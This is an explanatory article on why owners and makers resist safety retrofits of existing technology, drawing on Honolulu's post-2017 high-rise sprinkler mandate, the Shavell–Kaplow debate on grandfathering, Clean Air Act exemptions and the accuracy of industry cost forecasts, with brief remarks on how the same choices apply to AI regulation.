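# Incumbent resistance to retrofitting safety requirements onto technologies already in use

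## What is a safety retrofit, and what can a regulator do instead?

A safety retrofit is a change to something already in use so that it meets a safety requirement introduced after it was built. Regulators have ordered retrofits of apartment towers, diesel trucks, telephone networks, railways and nuclear reactors. The people who own, make or run the older equipment often fight such orders. They may want an exemption, more time, or somebody else to pay.

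The Marco Polo, a 36-story condominium tower in Honolulu, was built in 1971, four years before the city began to require fire sprinklers in new high-rises. In July 2017, a fire that started on the 26th floor killed four people. It also damaged more than 200 apartments and destroyed thirty, according to *The Marco Polo High-Rise Retrofit* (Hopkins, 2026). The fire chief said that day that sprinklers would have confined the fire to the apartment where it began (*3 dead in fire at Honolulu high-rise with no sprinklers*, Los Angeles Times, 2017). The following year, the city passed an ordinance covering all existing residential high-rises. It gave owners three years to evaluate their buildings for fire safety and seven years to pass the evaluation (*Sprinklers*, Honolulu Fire Department).

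The owners of those apartments were *incumbents*, meaning people who made, owned, ran or depended on a technology before a new rule passed. The *installed base* is all the units of a technology in use when the rule passes. In Honolulu, it was 323 properties with 38,747 apartments, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2022). A *retrofit* is a change to a unit already in use so that it meets a later requirement. The Marco Polo's owners finished theirs in October 2021.

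*Grandfathering* means exempting what already exists from a new rule, temporarily or permanently. It allowed the Marco Polo to stand for 42 years without the sprinklers that every newer tower had to have. Honolulu extended the sprinkler rule to existing commercial high-rises in 2001, according to a bill summary that Hawaii Free Press reprinted, but it left out residential ones. When the tower burned, most American cities likewise required sprinklers in new high-rises while many of their older residential towers had none, as the Associated Press reported in *Few US cities mandate sprinklers in old residential towers*.

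### The regulator's options

A regulator who wants safer buildings, trucks or reactors has to decide what to do about the ones already in use. The options range from leaving them alone to having them scrapped.

The lightest option is a permanent exemption. Honolulu's current fire code, in the Honolulu City Council's *Relating to the Adoption of the 2021 State Fire Code* (2025), never requires sprinklers in an existing residential high-rise if every apartment opens to the outside, with a continuous way out and no full-length interior corridor. This exemption has a safety reason, since residents of such a building do not have to escape down a smoke-filled hallway. Many permanent exemptions have no such reason and rely on the old units wearing out soon, which is unlikely with buildings.

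An exemption can also last until a *trigger*, an event such as a sale or a major modification. In the same Honolulu code, a commercial kitchen that changes owners must bring its old fire-extinguishing system up to the current standard. Triggers apply the requirement when money is changing hands anyway. They also give owners a reason to avoid the triggering event, a problem that became notorious with old power plants.

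A third choice is an exemption for a fixed period. San Francisco exempts certain residential buildings from its high-rise sprinkler rule until January 1, 2035, according to the San Francisco Fire Department's *Automatic Sprinkler System for Existing High-Rise Buildings*. If the regulator announces the future rule early enough for owners to recover their investment before it applies, the arrangement is called *prospective grandfathering*.

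Phased deadlines set different retrofit dates for different parts of the installed base, typically by age. California's rule for diesel trucks set its dates by the engine's model year. Honolulu at first set its deadlines for high-rises by height instead. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, owners who chose sprinklers had to have them in common areas by spring 2026 in buildings of 20 floors or more, and by spring 2028 in buildings of 10 to 19 floors. The city has since dropped the height tiers.

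An immediate retrofit allows almost no grace period. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to replace or modify a flight-control computer on certain Airbus A320-family jets before their next flight. Orders like this are normal in aviation, where a regulator can ground an aircraft, but closing an apartment building would make its residents homeless.

Forced retirement and recall are at the far end of the regulator's options. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set dates, based on age and size, after which single-hull oil tankers could no longer trade in American waters. A recall sends the unit back to its maker, and American vehicle safety law requires carmakers to repair safety defects free of charge. Because the manufacturer pays, a recall is much easier on the owner than retirement.

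Regulators also have tools outside this scale. They can let owners reach an acceptable level of safety by another route. After owners in Honolulu protested at the cost of compulsory sprinklers, the council let buildings pass a scored evaluation instead, which counts features such as alarms and exit routes. An owners' association that opts out of sprinklers must tell all current and future owners and residents. Regulators can also reward speed, as the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act did by offering an easier nitrogen-oxide standard to plants that adopted early. A third tool is the *liability shift*, which makes those who have not upgraded pay for the losses that the upgrade would have prevented. Card networks used it on shops that kept their old payment terminals.

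Insurance premiums can encourage owners to retrofit even without a rule. Sue Savio, who runs a Honolulu insurance agency, told Civil Beat (2024) that sprinklers could roughly halve a condominium's monthly insurance costs, while passing the evaluation would not lower them. If she is right, insurers do not regard the city's alternative as equivalent to sprinklers.

A legislature may adopt one option and end up with another. Honolulu's 2018 law set a deadline that has so far worked as an exemption for most existing towers. It gave owners until May 2024 to pass the evaluation, but the council moved the date to 2025, then to 2030, and then to May 2038, with a possible extension to 2048 for buildings that choose sprinklers and have already installed them in the common areas along the escape routes. According to Civil Beat, just over 20 of about 300 towers had an acceptable level of fire safety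 in August 2024.

San Francisco has also moved its deadlines, but the "five-year delay" applies only to the permit application, which owners must now file by 2032 instead of 2027. The deadline for installing the main riser and water connection moved three years, from 2031 to 2034, and the twelve-year limit for the whole job did not change. An owner who applies on the last day allowed will have three years to do everything else.

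### Who pays and who objects

The "industry" that resists a retrofit may include at least four parties: the technology's maker, its owner, its operator and its end user. Sometimes one party has several of these roles. For example, a trucker who owns one truck is both owner and operator. In an apartment tower, different parties have these roles, and Honolulu's code puts the duty on the association of apartment owners, not on the builder.

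Resistance to a retrofit can come from the people it is supposed to protect. Apartment owners on fixed incomes were among those who came to the Honolulu council in August 2017, a month after the fire. They said they could not afford sprinklers and would rather live with the risk (Claims Journal, 2017). A council finds it harder to dismiss their objections than a manufacturer's complaint about profits.

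Tenants, by contrast, worry about losing their homes during the work. San Francisco supervisor Danny Sauter, whose district has about 7,000 affected residents, raised this among his objections to the city's 2022 sprinkler mandate in the City of San Francisco's *Fire Sprinkler Mandate*. He also complained that the mandate passed without any analysis of its effects and that only three people commented at the hearing. The city now has an advisory council on exemptions, with seats for property owners, tenants, homeowners' associations and the design and construction trades. When the fire department judges hardship, it may consider whether the work would displace residents.

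The Marco Polo retrofit suggests that residents don't have to move out during the work. Hopkins, who works for the National Fire Sprinkler Association, a trade group, stresses that the building stayed fully occupied throughout. It did, but residents had to leave their apartments during the day, and when the pandemic kept them at home, the work stopped for several months, as Hawaii Business reported in *Older High-Rises on O‘ahu Pressured to Install Fire Sprinklers*.

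Cost figures need the same care, because nearly everyone who quotes one has a stake in it. Hopkins puts the Marco Polo project at $6.08 million, or about $10,700 per apartment, but that excludes $2 million that insurance paid toward the new alarm system. The full cost was roughly $14,200 per apartment. In San Francisco, officials had spoken of about $20,000 per apartment and homeowners of $200,000 to $300,000. *City-Commissioned Report Confirms That, For Some Older Buildings, Sprinkler System Installation Will...* (Barmann, 2026) describes a study for the city's Board of Supervisors that found both could be right. Installation might cost $15,000 per apartment in a building that already has some of the plumbing, and $225,000 or more in the oldest buildings. Because costs vary fifteenfold across about 126 buildings, a uniform mandate will be tolerable for some owners and ruinous for others,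 and the opposition will come from the owners facing ruin.

### Pipes, software and ways of using a thing

The difficulty of a retrofit depends largely on the kind of change it requires. A physical retrofit means going to every unit and altering it. To add sprinklers to an old tower, a fire engineer designs the system, a civil engineer checks whether the water main has enough pressure, and consultants check for asbestos. Then pipefitters and electricians work through the building apartment by apartment, and someone has to decide how to hide the pipes. The sprinkler retrofit at the Marco Polo tower ran from April 2019 to October 2021, and very little of that labor would carry over to a neighboring tower.

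A software update is costly to write and test but cheap to copy. Most of the Airbus jets in the 2025 order needed only an earlier version of their flight-control software, which took a few hours to load. A minority needed new hardware and waited longer. Software retrofits are cheap only if someone can reach every copy, and with AI that depends on how the model is distributed. A *hosted model* runs on computers its provider controls, and users reach it over a network, so the provider can change it for everybody at once. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download, copy and run the trained parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behavior). Its developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch.

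The third kind of change leaves the unit as it is and restricts how people use it. Honolulu's fire code forbids grills on apartment balconies without the fire department's approval, in both old and new towers. Such a rule can take effect immediately and requires no construction. Its weakness is enforcement, because residents have to keep obeying it, whereas a sprinkler stays in place once installed.

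### How common are age-based rules?

Economists use the term *vintage-differentiated regulation* for rules whose strictness depends on when a unit was built or sold. The most common form is grandfathering, which exempts old units, but some rules hold old units to a weaker standard instead. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, the economist Robert Stavins (2005) surveyed the practice in the United States and found it in almost every area he examined.

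Stavins's examples of age-based rules in federal environmental law include the Clean Air Act's standards for factories and power plants, cars and off-road engines, as well as a standard that applies only to buses built after the 1993 model year. The Clean Water Act has separate limits for public treatment plants that were running before July 1977. Drinking-water and hazardous-waste laws also distinguish by age, as do state rules on vehicle emissions and on energy efficiency in new construction. Outside environmental law, Stavins points to workplace safety, car safety, consumer products and building codes. The three main branches of American car regulation, emissions, safety and fuel economy, are all age-based.

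This list of examples shows that the approach is used in many fields, but not what share of safety rules exempt existing units. Stavins is also a critic of the practice. He accepts that building a safeguard into a new plant is often cheaper than adding it to an old one, and that changing the rules midway can seem unfair. But he objects that exemptions can make the original problem worse through *new source bias*: stricter rules for new units make replacement more expensive, so owners tend to keep old units longer and run them harder.

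The European Union's AI Act also treats some systems differently according to when they were *placed on the market*, the EU law term for first making a product or AI system available in the Union. Legislators elsewhere will face the same choice about systems that people already depend on. The older cases can help them understand why some retrofits succeeded while others stalled for decades or failed to get through a council. They can also help governments decide whether to write safety requirements for AI early, while the installed base is small and little is known about the risks, or wait until they know more but face more incumbents.

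## When is it right to exempt what already exists?

An exemption can make sense even when the new rule is a good one. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argued this with the example of a smoke scrubber, a device that removes pollution from a factory's exhaust. Suppose a factory bought a scrubber five years ago that met the rules of the time, and manufacturers now sell one that is cheaper and more effective. A new factory should install the new scrubber. The old factory would also have to pay full price for it, but the benefit would be only the additional pollution removed, because the old scrubber already removes some. If that additional benefit is worth less than the new scrubber costs, society does better to leave the old one in place.

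### The two-period model

Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, turned this into a model with two periods. In period 1, nobody knows how much harm the activity can do, and an accident might cause anywhere from $100,000 to $1 million of damage. By period 2 the true figure is known, perhaps because an accident has happened. Some firms operate in both periods, and others start up only in period 2. A firm that bought a durable precaution in period 1 can keep using it in period 2 at no extra cost. The aim is to minimize the sum of firms' spending on precautions and the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do.

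Say the old scrubber leaves a 7 percent risk of harm, and the harm turns out to be $700,000. A new scrubber would cost $20,000 and lower the risk to 5 percent. If the factory keeps the old scrubber, the expected harm is 7 percent of $700,000, or $49,000. If it switches, the expected harm falls to $35,000, but the price of the new scrubber brings the total to $55,000, so the factory should keep the old one.

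A new factory doesn't already have a scrubber. Shavell gives no figure for its risk without one, but if that risk were 10 percent, the factory should buy the new scrubber, which costs $20,000 and would reduce expected harm by $35,000.

If the harm rises to $900,000, it justifies a better scrubber that costs $22,000 and leaves a 4 percent risk. Keeping the old one means an expected harm of $63,000. Switching costs $22,000 and leaves an expected harm of $36,000, for a total of $58,000. At this level of harm, the old factory should switch too, and the regulator should end its exemption.

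In general, the old factory should keep its device as long as

C > (p_old − p_new) × H

where C is the price of the new device, p_old and p_new are the probabilities of harm with the old and new devices, and H is the size of the harm. For a new factory, the much higher risk of having no device at all takes the place of p_old.

Shavell's example of two scrubbers is not quite consistent. If the $22,000 model is on sale, it is also the better buy when the harm is $700,000, since it would bring the total down to $50,000. The old factory should still stay as it is, but this saves only $1,000, and the saving disappears once the harm passes about $733,000. The exemption in this example is right only if somebody has measured the harm fairly precisely.

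Real devices also need upkeep, have some resale value and cost money to remove. Shavell adds these complications one at a time, and each reverses the answer.

| Situation | Net cost of switching | Extra harm avoided | The old factory should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $700,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | keep |
| Same, but the old device needs $9,000 of upkeep | $11,000 | $14,000 | switch |
| Same, but the old device would sell for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | switch |
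| Harm of $900,000 | $22,000 | $27,000 | switch |
| Same, but removal and rebuilding cost $8,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | keep |
| Same, but a renovation cuts that $8,000 to $1,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | switch |

The renovation in the last row illustrates the economic argument for triggers. If a factory has already stopped production and hired engineers for another job, replacing the scrubber at the same time is cheap. But the size of a renovation is a poor guide to how much cheaper the retrofit has become. A factory that spends heavily on a new staff cafeteria may lose its exemption even though the work did not make a new scrubber easier to install, and that risk may deter the owner from building the cafeteria.

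All of this assumes that the old factory already has a scrubber. If it doesn't, installing one reduces harm as much as it would in a new factory, and the only argument left for an exemption is that installation costs more in an old building. Honolulu's older towers had no sprinklers, so the economic case for exempting them rested entirely on the extra cost of running pipes through finished apartments.

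That cost can vary widely, as it does in San Francisco, and a regulator who goes by the average will make mistakes. In one of Shavell's examples, an exemption is justified for any firm whose transition costs exceed $10,000. The average is $15,000, so the regulator exempts every firm, including one that could have made the change for $5,000. If the average were below $10,000, the regulator would force the change on every firm, including those that should have been exempt.

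The model also implies that a regulator who expects to exempt existing equipment later should require more at the start. The average of the possible harms is $550,000, and Shavell shows that firms in period 1 should buy a somewhat better device than one suited to a harm of that size, because the device will probably stay in use after the facts are known.

### Inspections and strict liability

The argument for exemptions fails when firms have to repeat the precaution in every period. Suppose the precaution is to check a tank of toxic waste for leaks three times a week. Last year's checks do not reduce this year's risk or make this year's checks cheaper. If the waste turns out to be more dangerous than expected, old and new firms should both check more often, and neither should be exempt. Shavell knew of no law that exempts behavior people can easily change, such as how fast they drive.

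Whether to exempt an existing precaution depends on whether it is durable, and training can be durable as well as equipment. An airline that has trained its mechanics to overhaul an engine in a particular way benefits from that training at every overhaul. A new procedure would make some of that training useless, just as a new scrubber would make the old one scrap.

Shavell's other limit is *strict liability*, a legal rule under which a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under this rule, the old factory's owner decides whether to switch. If the harm is $700,000, the owner keeps the scrubber, because the expected damages of $49,000 are less than the $55,000 that switching would cost. If the harm is $900,000, the expected damages exceed that cost, so the owner switches. The regulator does not need to know anything about upkeep or resale values. Exempting the factory, for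 instance by capping its damages at the level people expected in period 1, would only weaken the owner's reasons to take care. The same holds for a pollution tax equal to the expected harm.

An ordinary exemption spares the owner from buying the new device and from paying for the harm that the old one still allows. Under strict liability, an owner who keeps the old device still pays for that harm.

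### Is a new law like a flood?

Louis Kaplow, Shavell's colleague at Harvard, is much more skeptical of exemptions. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty an investor faces. Governments normally leave investors to deal with falling demand or a rival's invention by insuring and diversifying, and Kaplow saw little reason to treat a change in the law differently.

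He later explained the problem by comparing it to floods in *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003). If people expect the government to pay for flood damage, they will build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years and pass on the losses when it floods. Similarly, a manufacturer who expects the government to cover its losses from a ban will make too much of a product that may prove dangerous. If it expects to bear those losses itself, it will make less, and it will cut back further when the danger is more likely. Private insurance has a similar weakness, since insured people tend to take less care, but Kaplow found in a formal model that government relief is still inefficient.

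By this reasoning, exempting the existing makers of a dangerous product is worse than banning it and compensating them, because exempt makers go on producing. Delaying the rule for everybody is worse still, because new producers can hurry in before the deadline. Kaplow would sometimes apply a new rule retroactively, so that the maker of a product that was dangerous all along also pays for the earlier harm. Otherwise, makers would have no reason to worry about harm that regulators had not yet noticed.

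Shavell replied that all this is correct for strict liability and taxes but mostly wrong for regulatory standards. A competent regulator exempts a factory only when a new scrubber would cost more than it is worth, so the exemption doesn't prevent any change that society should want. The prospect of an exemption also can't lead the factory to buy a worse scrubber in period 1, because the regulator decides which scrubber it buys and has already allowed for what might be learned later.

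The second half of this reply assumes that a rule existed in period 1. Often there was none, as Shavell himself observes, and the owner was free to choose how much to build, where to build it and whether to leave room for safety equipment. An owner who is confident of an exemption has no reason to leave room, so the later retrofit will cost more, and the owner will then cite that higher cost as the argument for the exemption. Kaplow therefore has the stronger argument on technologies that nobody regulated when they were new.

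Shavell also concludes that exemptions are right less often than his basic model suggests, because of their effect on regulated firms. A firm that meets a standard does not pay for the harm it still causes, so there is already too much of the harmful activity. The promise of an exemption adds to it by encouraging firms to enter early to qualify.

Kaplow's argument also has weak points. It assumes that the new rule is a good one, and Kaplow accepts that an exemption does some good if it weakens a mistaken rule. He also assumes that investors know in advance how the government will treat them. Once the equipment exists, refusing relief cannot change the decision to build it. Kaplow answers that if the government keeps granting relief, future owners will expect it. Neither he nor Shavell offers evidence on how far owners of factories or apartment towers plan around future exemptions.

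Much of the disagreement disappears if owners may keep their old equipment but must pay for the harm it does. In the $700,000 example, the old factory keeps its scrubber, so nobody wastes $20,000 on a new one. The factory also faces $49,000 in expected damages, which gives it a strong incentive to plan ahead. Shavell recommends strict liability or pollution taxes largely for this reason. Either would also spare regulators from deciding who deserves an exemption. Both are harder to apply where a court cannot trace the harm to its source or the owner could not pay for it.

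### Did owners have a right to rely on the old rules?

Many people defend exemptions as fair, regardless of the economics. When the US Congress added new pollution requirements to the Clean Air Act in 1977, it exempted existing plants. According to Hsu (2006), the argument was that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that democratic governments do not change the rules after people have acted on them. On this view, owners should not be penalized for lacking pollution controls that no law required when they built their plants.

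Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, both lawyers, answered this argument in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, published in The Regulatory Review. They doubt that any investor can reasonably believe the law will never change, since laws change often and sometimes predictably. Like Kaplow, they compare the risk of legal change to market risks, from which society does not protect investors.

Kaplow's more basic objection is that the argument from reliance is circular. Owners' expectations depend on whether governments usually grant exemptions, so those expectations cannot settle whether governments should grant them. He gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to medical school. The value of that decision depends on future tax rates, insurance law, immigration rules, malpractice verdicts and much else, yet new doctors generally get no guarantee against changes in any of them.

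Those who want to protect people's reliance on existing rules also claim that people will stop investing if the rules keep getting stricter. Shavell agrees that investment will fall but denies that this is generally bad, because firms that only have to meet a standard already do too much of the harmful activity.

These replies work against a general right to the old rules, but they have less force against an owner who had no warning. Someone who bought an apartment in the Marco Polo in 1971 had a better complaint than someone who bought after 2001, when Honolulu extended its sprinkler rule to old commercial towers and a similar rule for homes became foreseeable. A government can also give warning deliberately, through prospective grandfathering. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018), writing about natural gas, argue that careful planning for future rules can overcome objections based on property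 rights.

### Owners who cannot insure

Foreseeing a new rule does not help people much if they can neither afford to comply nor insure against it. The Honolulu residents on fixed incomes who opposed compulsory sprinklers were in roughly this position. Kaplow's 1986 case against relief relies on markets to spread the risk, but he did not ask whether anyone sells insurance against a change in the law. Shavell also rejected financial relief for owners in 2008, on the assumption that private insurance was available.

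Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, checked insurers' product lists and the standard textbooks, asked specialists, and found that insurance against losses from legal change barely exists. There are a few exceptions. Companies can insure against a foreign government seizing their assets, for example, and ordinary liability policies give some protection when courts expand liability. But a gas station owner cannot buy a policy that pays for new underground tanks if the government bans the old kind.

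Part of the explanation is that a new rule affects all policyholders at once. An insurer that sold $1 billion of coverage against a rule with a 1 percent chance of passing would need the whole $1 billion in reserve. It would need only about $12 million for $1 billion of car theft coverage if each car had a 1 percent chance of being stolen, because the cars would not all be stolen at once. If reserves cost 4 percent a year to hold, premiums for coverage against the new rule would have to be five times the expected losses. Shavell does not find this explanation fully satisfying, since large reinsurers and investors ought to be able to absorb such risks.

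Whatever the reason, the lack of insurance changes which rule is best. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis tightens a safety standard until the last dollar spent on safety prevents a dollar of harm. At that point, relaxing the standard slightly costs society almost nothing, but it reduces a large loss that owners cannot insure against, which benefits those who dislike risk. Shavell therefore concludes that the standard should be softer than the usual analysis recommends. Delays, phased deadlines and exemptions all soften it.

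This argument applies far more strongly to some incumbents than to others. Shavell thinks a publicly held company facing a modest change in a workplace safety rule should get essentially no leniency, because its shareholders can spread the risk across many investments. Kaplow likewise treats large companies with many shareholders as nearly indifferent to risk. The argument therefore supports leniency for a retired apartment owner or a trucker with one truck, but not for an electric utility.

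The government could also show leniency by paying for the gas station's new tanks. It could then keep the standard strict, and the owner would bear no risk. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, had already proposed that government compensation might substitute for the missing insurance. Kaplow's point about flood plains also applies to such payments, because an owner who expects the government to buy the next set of tanks has less reason to choose good ones now.

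### Why Shavell rejects the power-plant exemption

The best-known American exemption is in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which exempted existing power plants from the federal standards that applied to newer ones. Shavell, who defends such exemptions, thinks some exemption was reasonable because adding pollution controls to an old plant is expensive and may require changes to its design. His main objection is that the exemption had no time limit.

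An exemption that is right at first can become wrong as a plant ages. Old equipment costs more to maintain over time, so keeping it saves less. Pollution controls improve, so a retrofit achieves more. In this case the harm also turned out to be worse than people had thought, notably because of global warming. Shavell would have limited the exemption's duration or made owners produce evidence for continuing it.

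He does not object to permanent exemptions as such. If a new zoning rule requires houses to be 50 feet from the road, a house already standing at 30 feet can reasonably stay there forever. Moving it would cost tens of thousands of dollars, the benefit would be mostly aesthetic, and neither the cost nor the benefit is likely to change much.

Shavell also objects that, in important situations, an old plant could lose its exemption only if a modification increased its pollution. An owner could therefore carry out extensive work without installing modern controls as long as emissions did not rise, even though a retrofit would have been cheapest then, with engineers on site and the plant shut down. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, similarly criticize exemptions without significant limits, which they say create bad incentives and cannot be justified as fair.

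Revesz and Lienke do not think Congress should have held old plants to the new standards immediately. They suggest it could have exempted each plant until it was 30 years old, the end of its expected working life, or followed the model of the Clean Water Act of 1972. That act gave existing facilities five years to meet a fairly lax standard and six more years to meet a stricter one, which was almost as strict as the standard for new facilities.

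Shavell's model cannot explain why Congress chose an open-ended exemption instead, and he does not claim that it can. He acknowledges that exemptions serve incumbents' selfish interests, since incumbents can benefit from them without appearing to oppose a new law, and he suspects this is why there may be too many exemptions.

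## Why do incumbents resist, and when do they change sides?

A safety rule can do more good than harm and still fail, because the people who pay for it are often easier to organize than the people it protects. Suppose a retrofit would cost 100 factory owners $1 million each and give 10 million neighbors cleaner air worth $20 apiece. The benefits are twice the costs, but each owner has $1 million at stake and only 99 others to coordinate with, while each neighbor has too little at stake to pay for lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of inaction in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each neighbor would enjoy the cleaner air whether or not they had campaigned for it, so most leave the work to others.

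This theory fits factories better than Honolulu's apartment towers, where the owners who opposed sprinklers were also the people at risk. They knew roughly what installing them would cost, but a fire might never happen.

### Factories that nobody has built yet

Incumbents have little reason to oppose a rule that applies only to newcomers, and Stavins argues that they may even want one. Suppose a pollution standard makes every factory in an industry cut its output, which raises the price. If the standard is not too severe, the price will exceed the average cost of production, and existing firms will earn extra profits. Normally those profits would attract new competitors until the price fell again, but a stricter standard for new factories helps keep competitors out. Firms that don't plan to expand gain the most, because the stricter standard also applies to their rivals' new plants. Stavins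 builds on the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit.

Legislators have their own reasons to prefer rules that are stricter for new plants than for existing ones. If a retrofit order closes a factory, the workers who lose their jobs know they've been harmed and who represents them, while people who might get jobs at a replacement factory elsewhere don't yet know they would benefit. The cost of a retrofit is also easy to see, whereas the cost of safety equipment in a new plant is hidden in the price of the whole project. Environmental groups often support strict standards for new plants too, because such standards are at least symbolic progress.

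Stavins offers this to explain why age-based rules are so common, but does not test it. Legislators might exempt old plants simply because retrofits are expensive, and the two motives are hard to tell apart.

### How incumbents resist

After Congress required cars in 1970 to become about 90 percent cleaner by the 1975 model year, American carmakers resisted in many of the usual ways, including forecasting high costs. The Society of Automotive Engineers predicted that catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas, could add $860 to the price and running costs of a 1976 car. The average car then cost less than $5,000, according to & the West's *California's Vehicle Emissions Fight Continues a 50-Year Struggle*.

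Incumbents may also claim that a safety device is dangerous. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reports that Chrysler thought catalytic converters were unreliable and might start fires because they ran so hot. Chrysler used a different system in 1975 and 1976 but installed converters in 1977, when the emissions limits became too strict for its own system.

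Incumbents often cite uncertain science when they ask for delay. In the 1970s the chemical company DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research before restricting a coolant that might damage the ozone layer. More recently, technology companies have lobbied for later deadlines in the EU's AI Act.

Smaller firms can ask for an exemption by arguing that a uniform rule hurts them more than it hurts larger firms. Chrysler made this complaint, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could let small domestic carmakers such as American Motors emit twice the normal limit of nitrogen oxides in 1981 and 1982.

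Incumbents can sue if a rule passes. According to JD Supra, in 2015 the EPA moved some hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that trap heat in the atmosphere, from its list of safe substitutes to its list of prohibited ones. Two manufacturers, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, sued the agency and won.

A company can also warn that the product will disappear. General Motors came close to this in September 1970, though it did not openly threaten to stop selling cars. Its president, E.M. Cole, told the Senate that meeting the 1975 limits "simply is not technologically possible within the time frame required." Each car that broke the limits could bring a fine of up to $10,000, so if Cole was right, the company would have had few cars it could afford to sell.

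### Were the cost forecasts right?

Industry forecasts of the cost of regulation have usually been too high. Several reviews that compared predictions with later costs found that regulators' forecasts were more accurate. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) surveys ten such reviews, including most of those below.

| Review | Whose forecasts | Rules compared | Forecasts that were too high |
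|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett (1980) | industry | 5 | 4 |
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett (1980) | EPA | 5 | 3 |
| Hodges (1997) | industry | 12 | 12 |
| Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) | regulators | 28 | 14 |
| Office of Management and Budget (2005) | regulators | 40 | 16 |

Hodges's result is the most striking, with 11 of the 12 cost forecasts he examined more than double the later figure. But Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) report in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that some of those later figures were themselves forecasts. Their working paper covered 25 rules, and they counted a forecast as accurate if it came within 25 percent of the actual cost.

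Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) found, in the published version of *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. Sometimes the total was low because firms did not fully comply, not because safety was cheaper than expected. Steelmakers, for example, spent far less than predicted on a 1976 rule to protect workers at coke ovens, mainly because many of them did not do everything it required. The EPA and the federal workplace safety agency underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it.

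Some costs fell because people found cheaper ways to comply. Officials estimated that a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic contaminant, would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers reduced the contamination and had to destroy only three. Industry forecasts for cutting sulfur dioxide from power plants ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150.

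Simpson, an economist at the EPA, warns that averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the regulator predicts $100 million. That forecast is right on average, but it will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it. The average ratio is therefore 1.33, which looks like a 33 percent overestimate. Simpson used a different test on the 18 rules with usable figures and found no clear evidence that regulators' forecasts were biased. But 18 rules are too few to rule out a bias, and individual forecasts were often badly wrong. One was about a fifth of the actual cost and another was eleven times too high.

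Such forecasts may go wrong because firms comply in unexpected ways. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that firms had done so with ten of them. For example, the EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their existing long-distance locomotives over ten years to meet a new standard, but they rebuilt only about 6 percent. The railways may have avoided triggering the standard by putting off rebuilds and accepting higher running costs.

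Carmakers' forecasts of the cost of emission controls in the 1970s were less reliable than the regulator's. In the EPA's own comparison, which Chen and colleagues cite, the agency's forecasts came within 20 percent of the actual cost, while manufacturers' forecasts ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. The converters used to meet the 1975 limits saved drivers between $65 and $310 overall, according to different estimates that included benefits such as lower fuel use.

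The $860 forecast included running costs and assumed that cars would need extra equipment to meet a strict nitrogen-oxide limit in 1976. Congress later postponed and loosened that limit, so the engineers had priced a tougher rule than the one that took effect. This makes the forecast harder to judge against later analyses, which put the price increase at no more than half that amount and led & the West to call the forecast a significant exaggeration.

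Carmakers were also partly right about the timing. The hydrocarbon limit planned for 1975 took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. The nitrogen-oxide limit planned for 1976 did not become the federal standard until 1994. Still, the industry might have met the limits sooner, since its resistance contributed to the delays. Chrysler, for example, spent at most 16 percent as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford.

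Other industries have had good reason to doubt that new technology would arrive in time. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, expected lead smelters to adopt cleaner processes, but the only American smelter using one went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The industry relied mainly on respirators instead.

Delay can also make an accurate forecast look like a false alarm. Harrington and colleagues describe an industry that predicts ruinous costs and wins a postponement, during which engineers find a cheaper method. When the rule takes effect, it costs much less than predicted, and critics accuse the industry of exaggerating, though the forecast may have been about right for the original deadline. A regulator should therefore ask whether a high forecast depends on the deadline, because a later one might solve the problem without a permanent exemption.

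### When incumbents want the rule

Firms in the same industry rarely face the same costs. As Stavins points out, a company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule would cost its competitors more. It may also support a rule because it sells the product that everybody else would have to buy.

Firms that have already complied have another reason to support a requirement, because a delay would help competitors that have not spent the money. Some California truck fleets sued to keep a deadline in place. The Air-Conditioning, Heating and Refrigeration Institute, a trade group, joined 35 other industry and environmental organizations in asking the EPA to phase down coolants called HFCs. It later told Courthouse News that home appliance makers would almost completely stop using HFCs in refrigerators by the end of the year.

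Incumbents may also accept a rule to avoid a worse one. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California on an average fuel economy of about 51 miles per gallon by 2026, a slightly easier target than the state's existing requirement of 54.5 by 2025. The companies also got the assurance of a single standard while the federal government was trying to take away California's power to set its own standards.

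### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were among DuPont's most successful products. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s, DuPont owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air*, a history of the company's strategy (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

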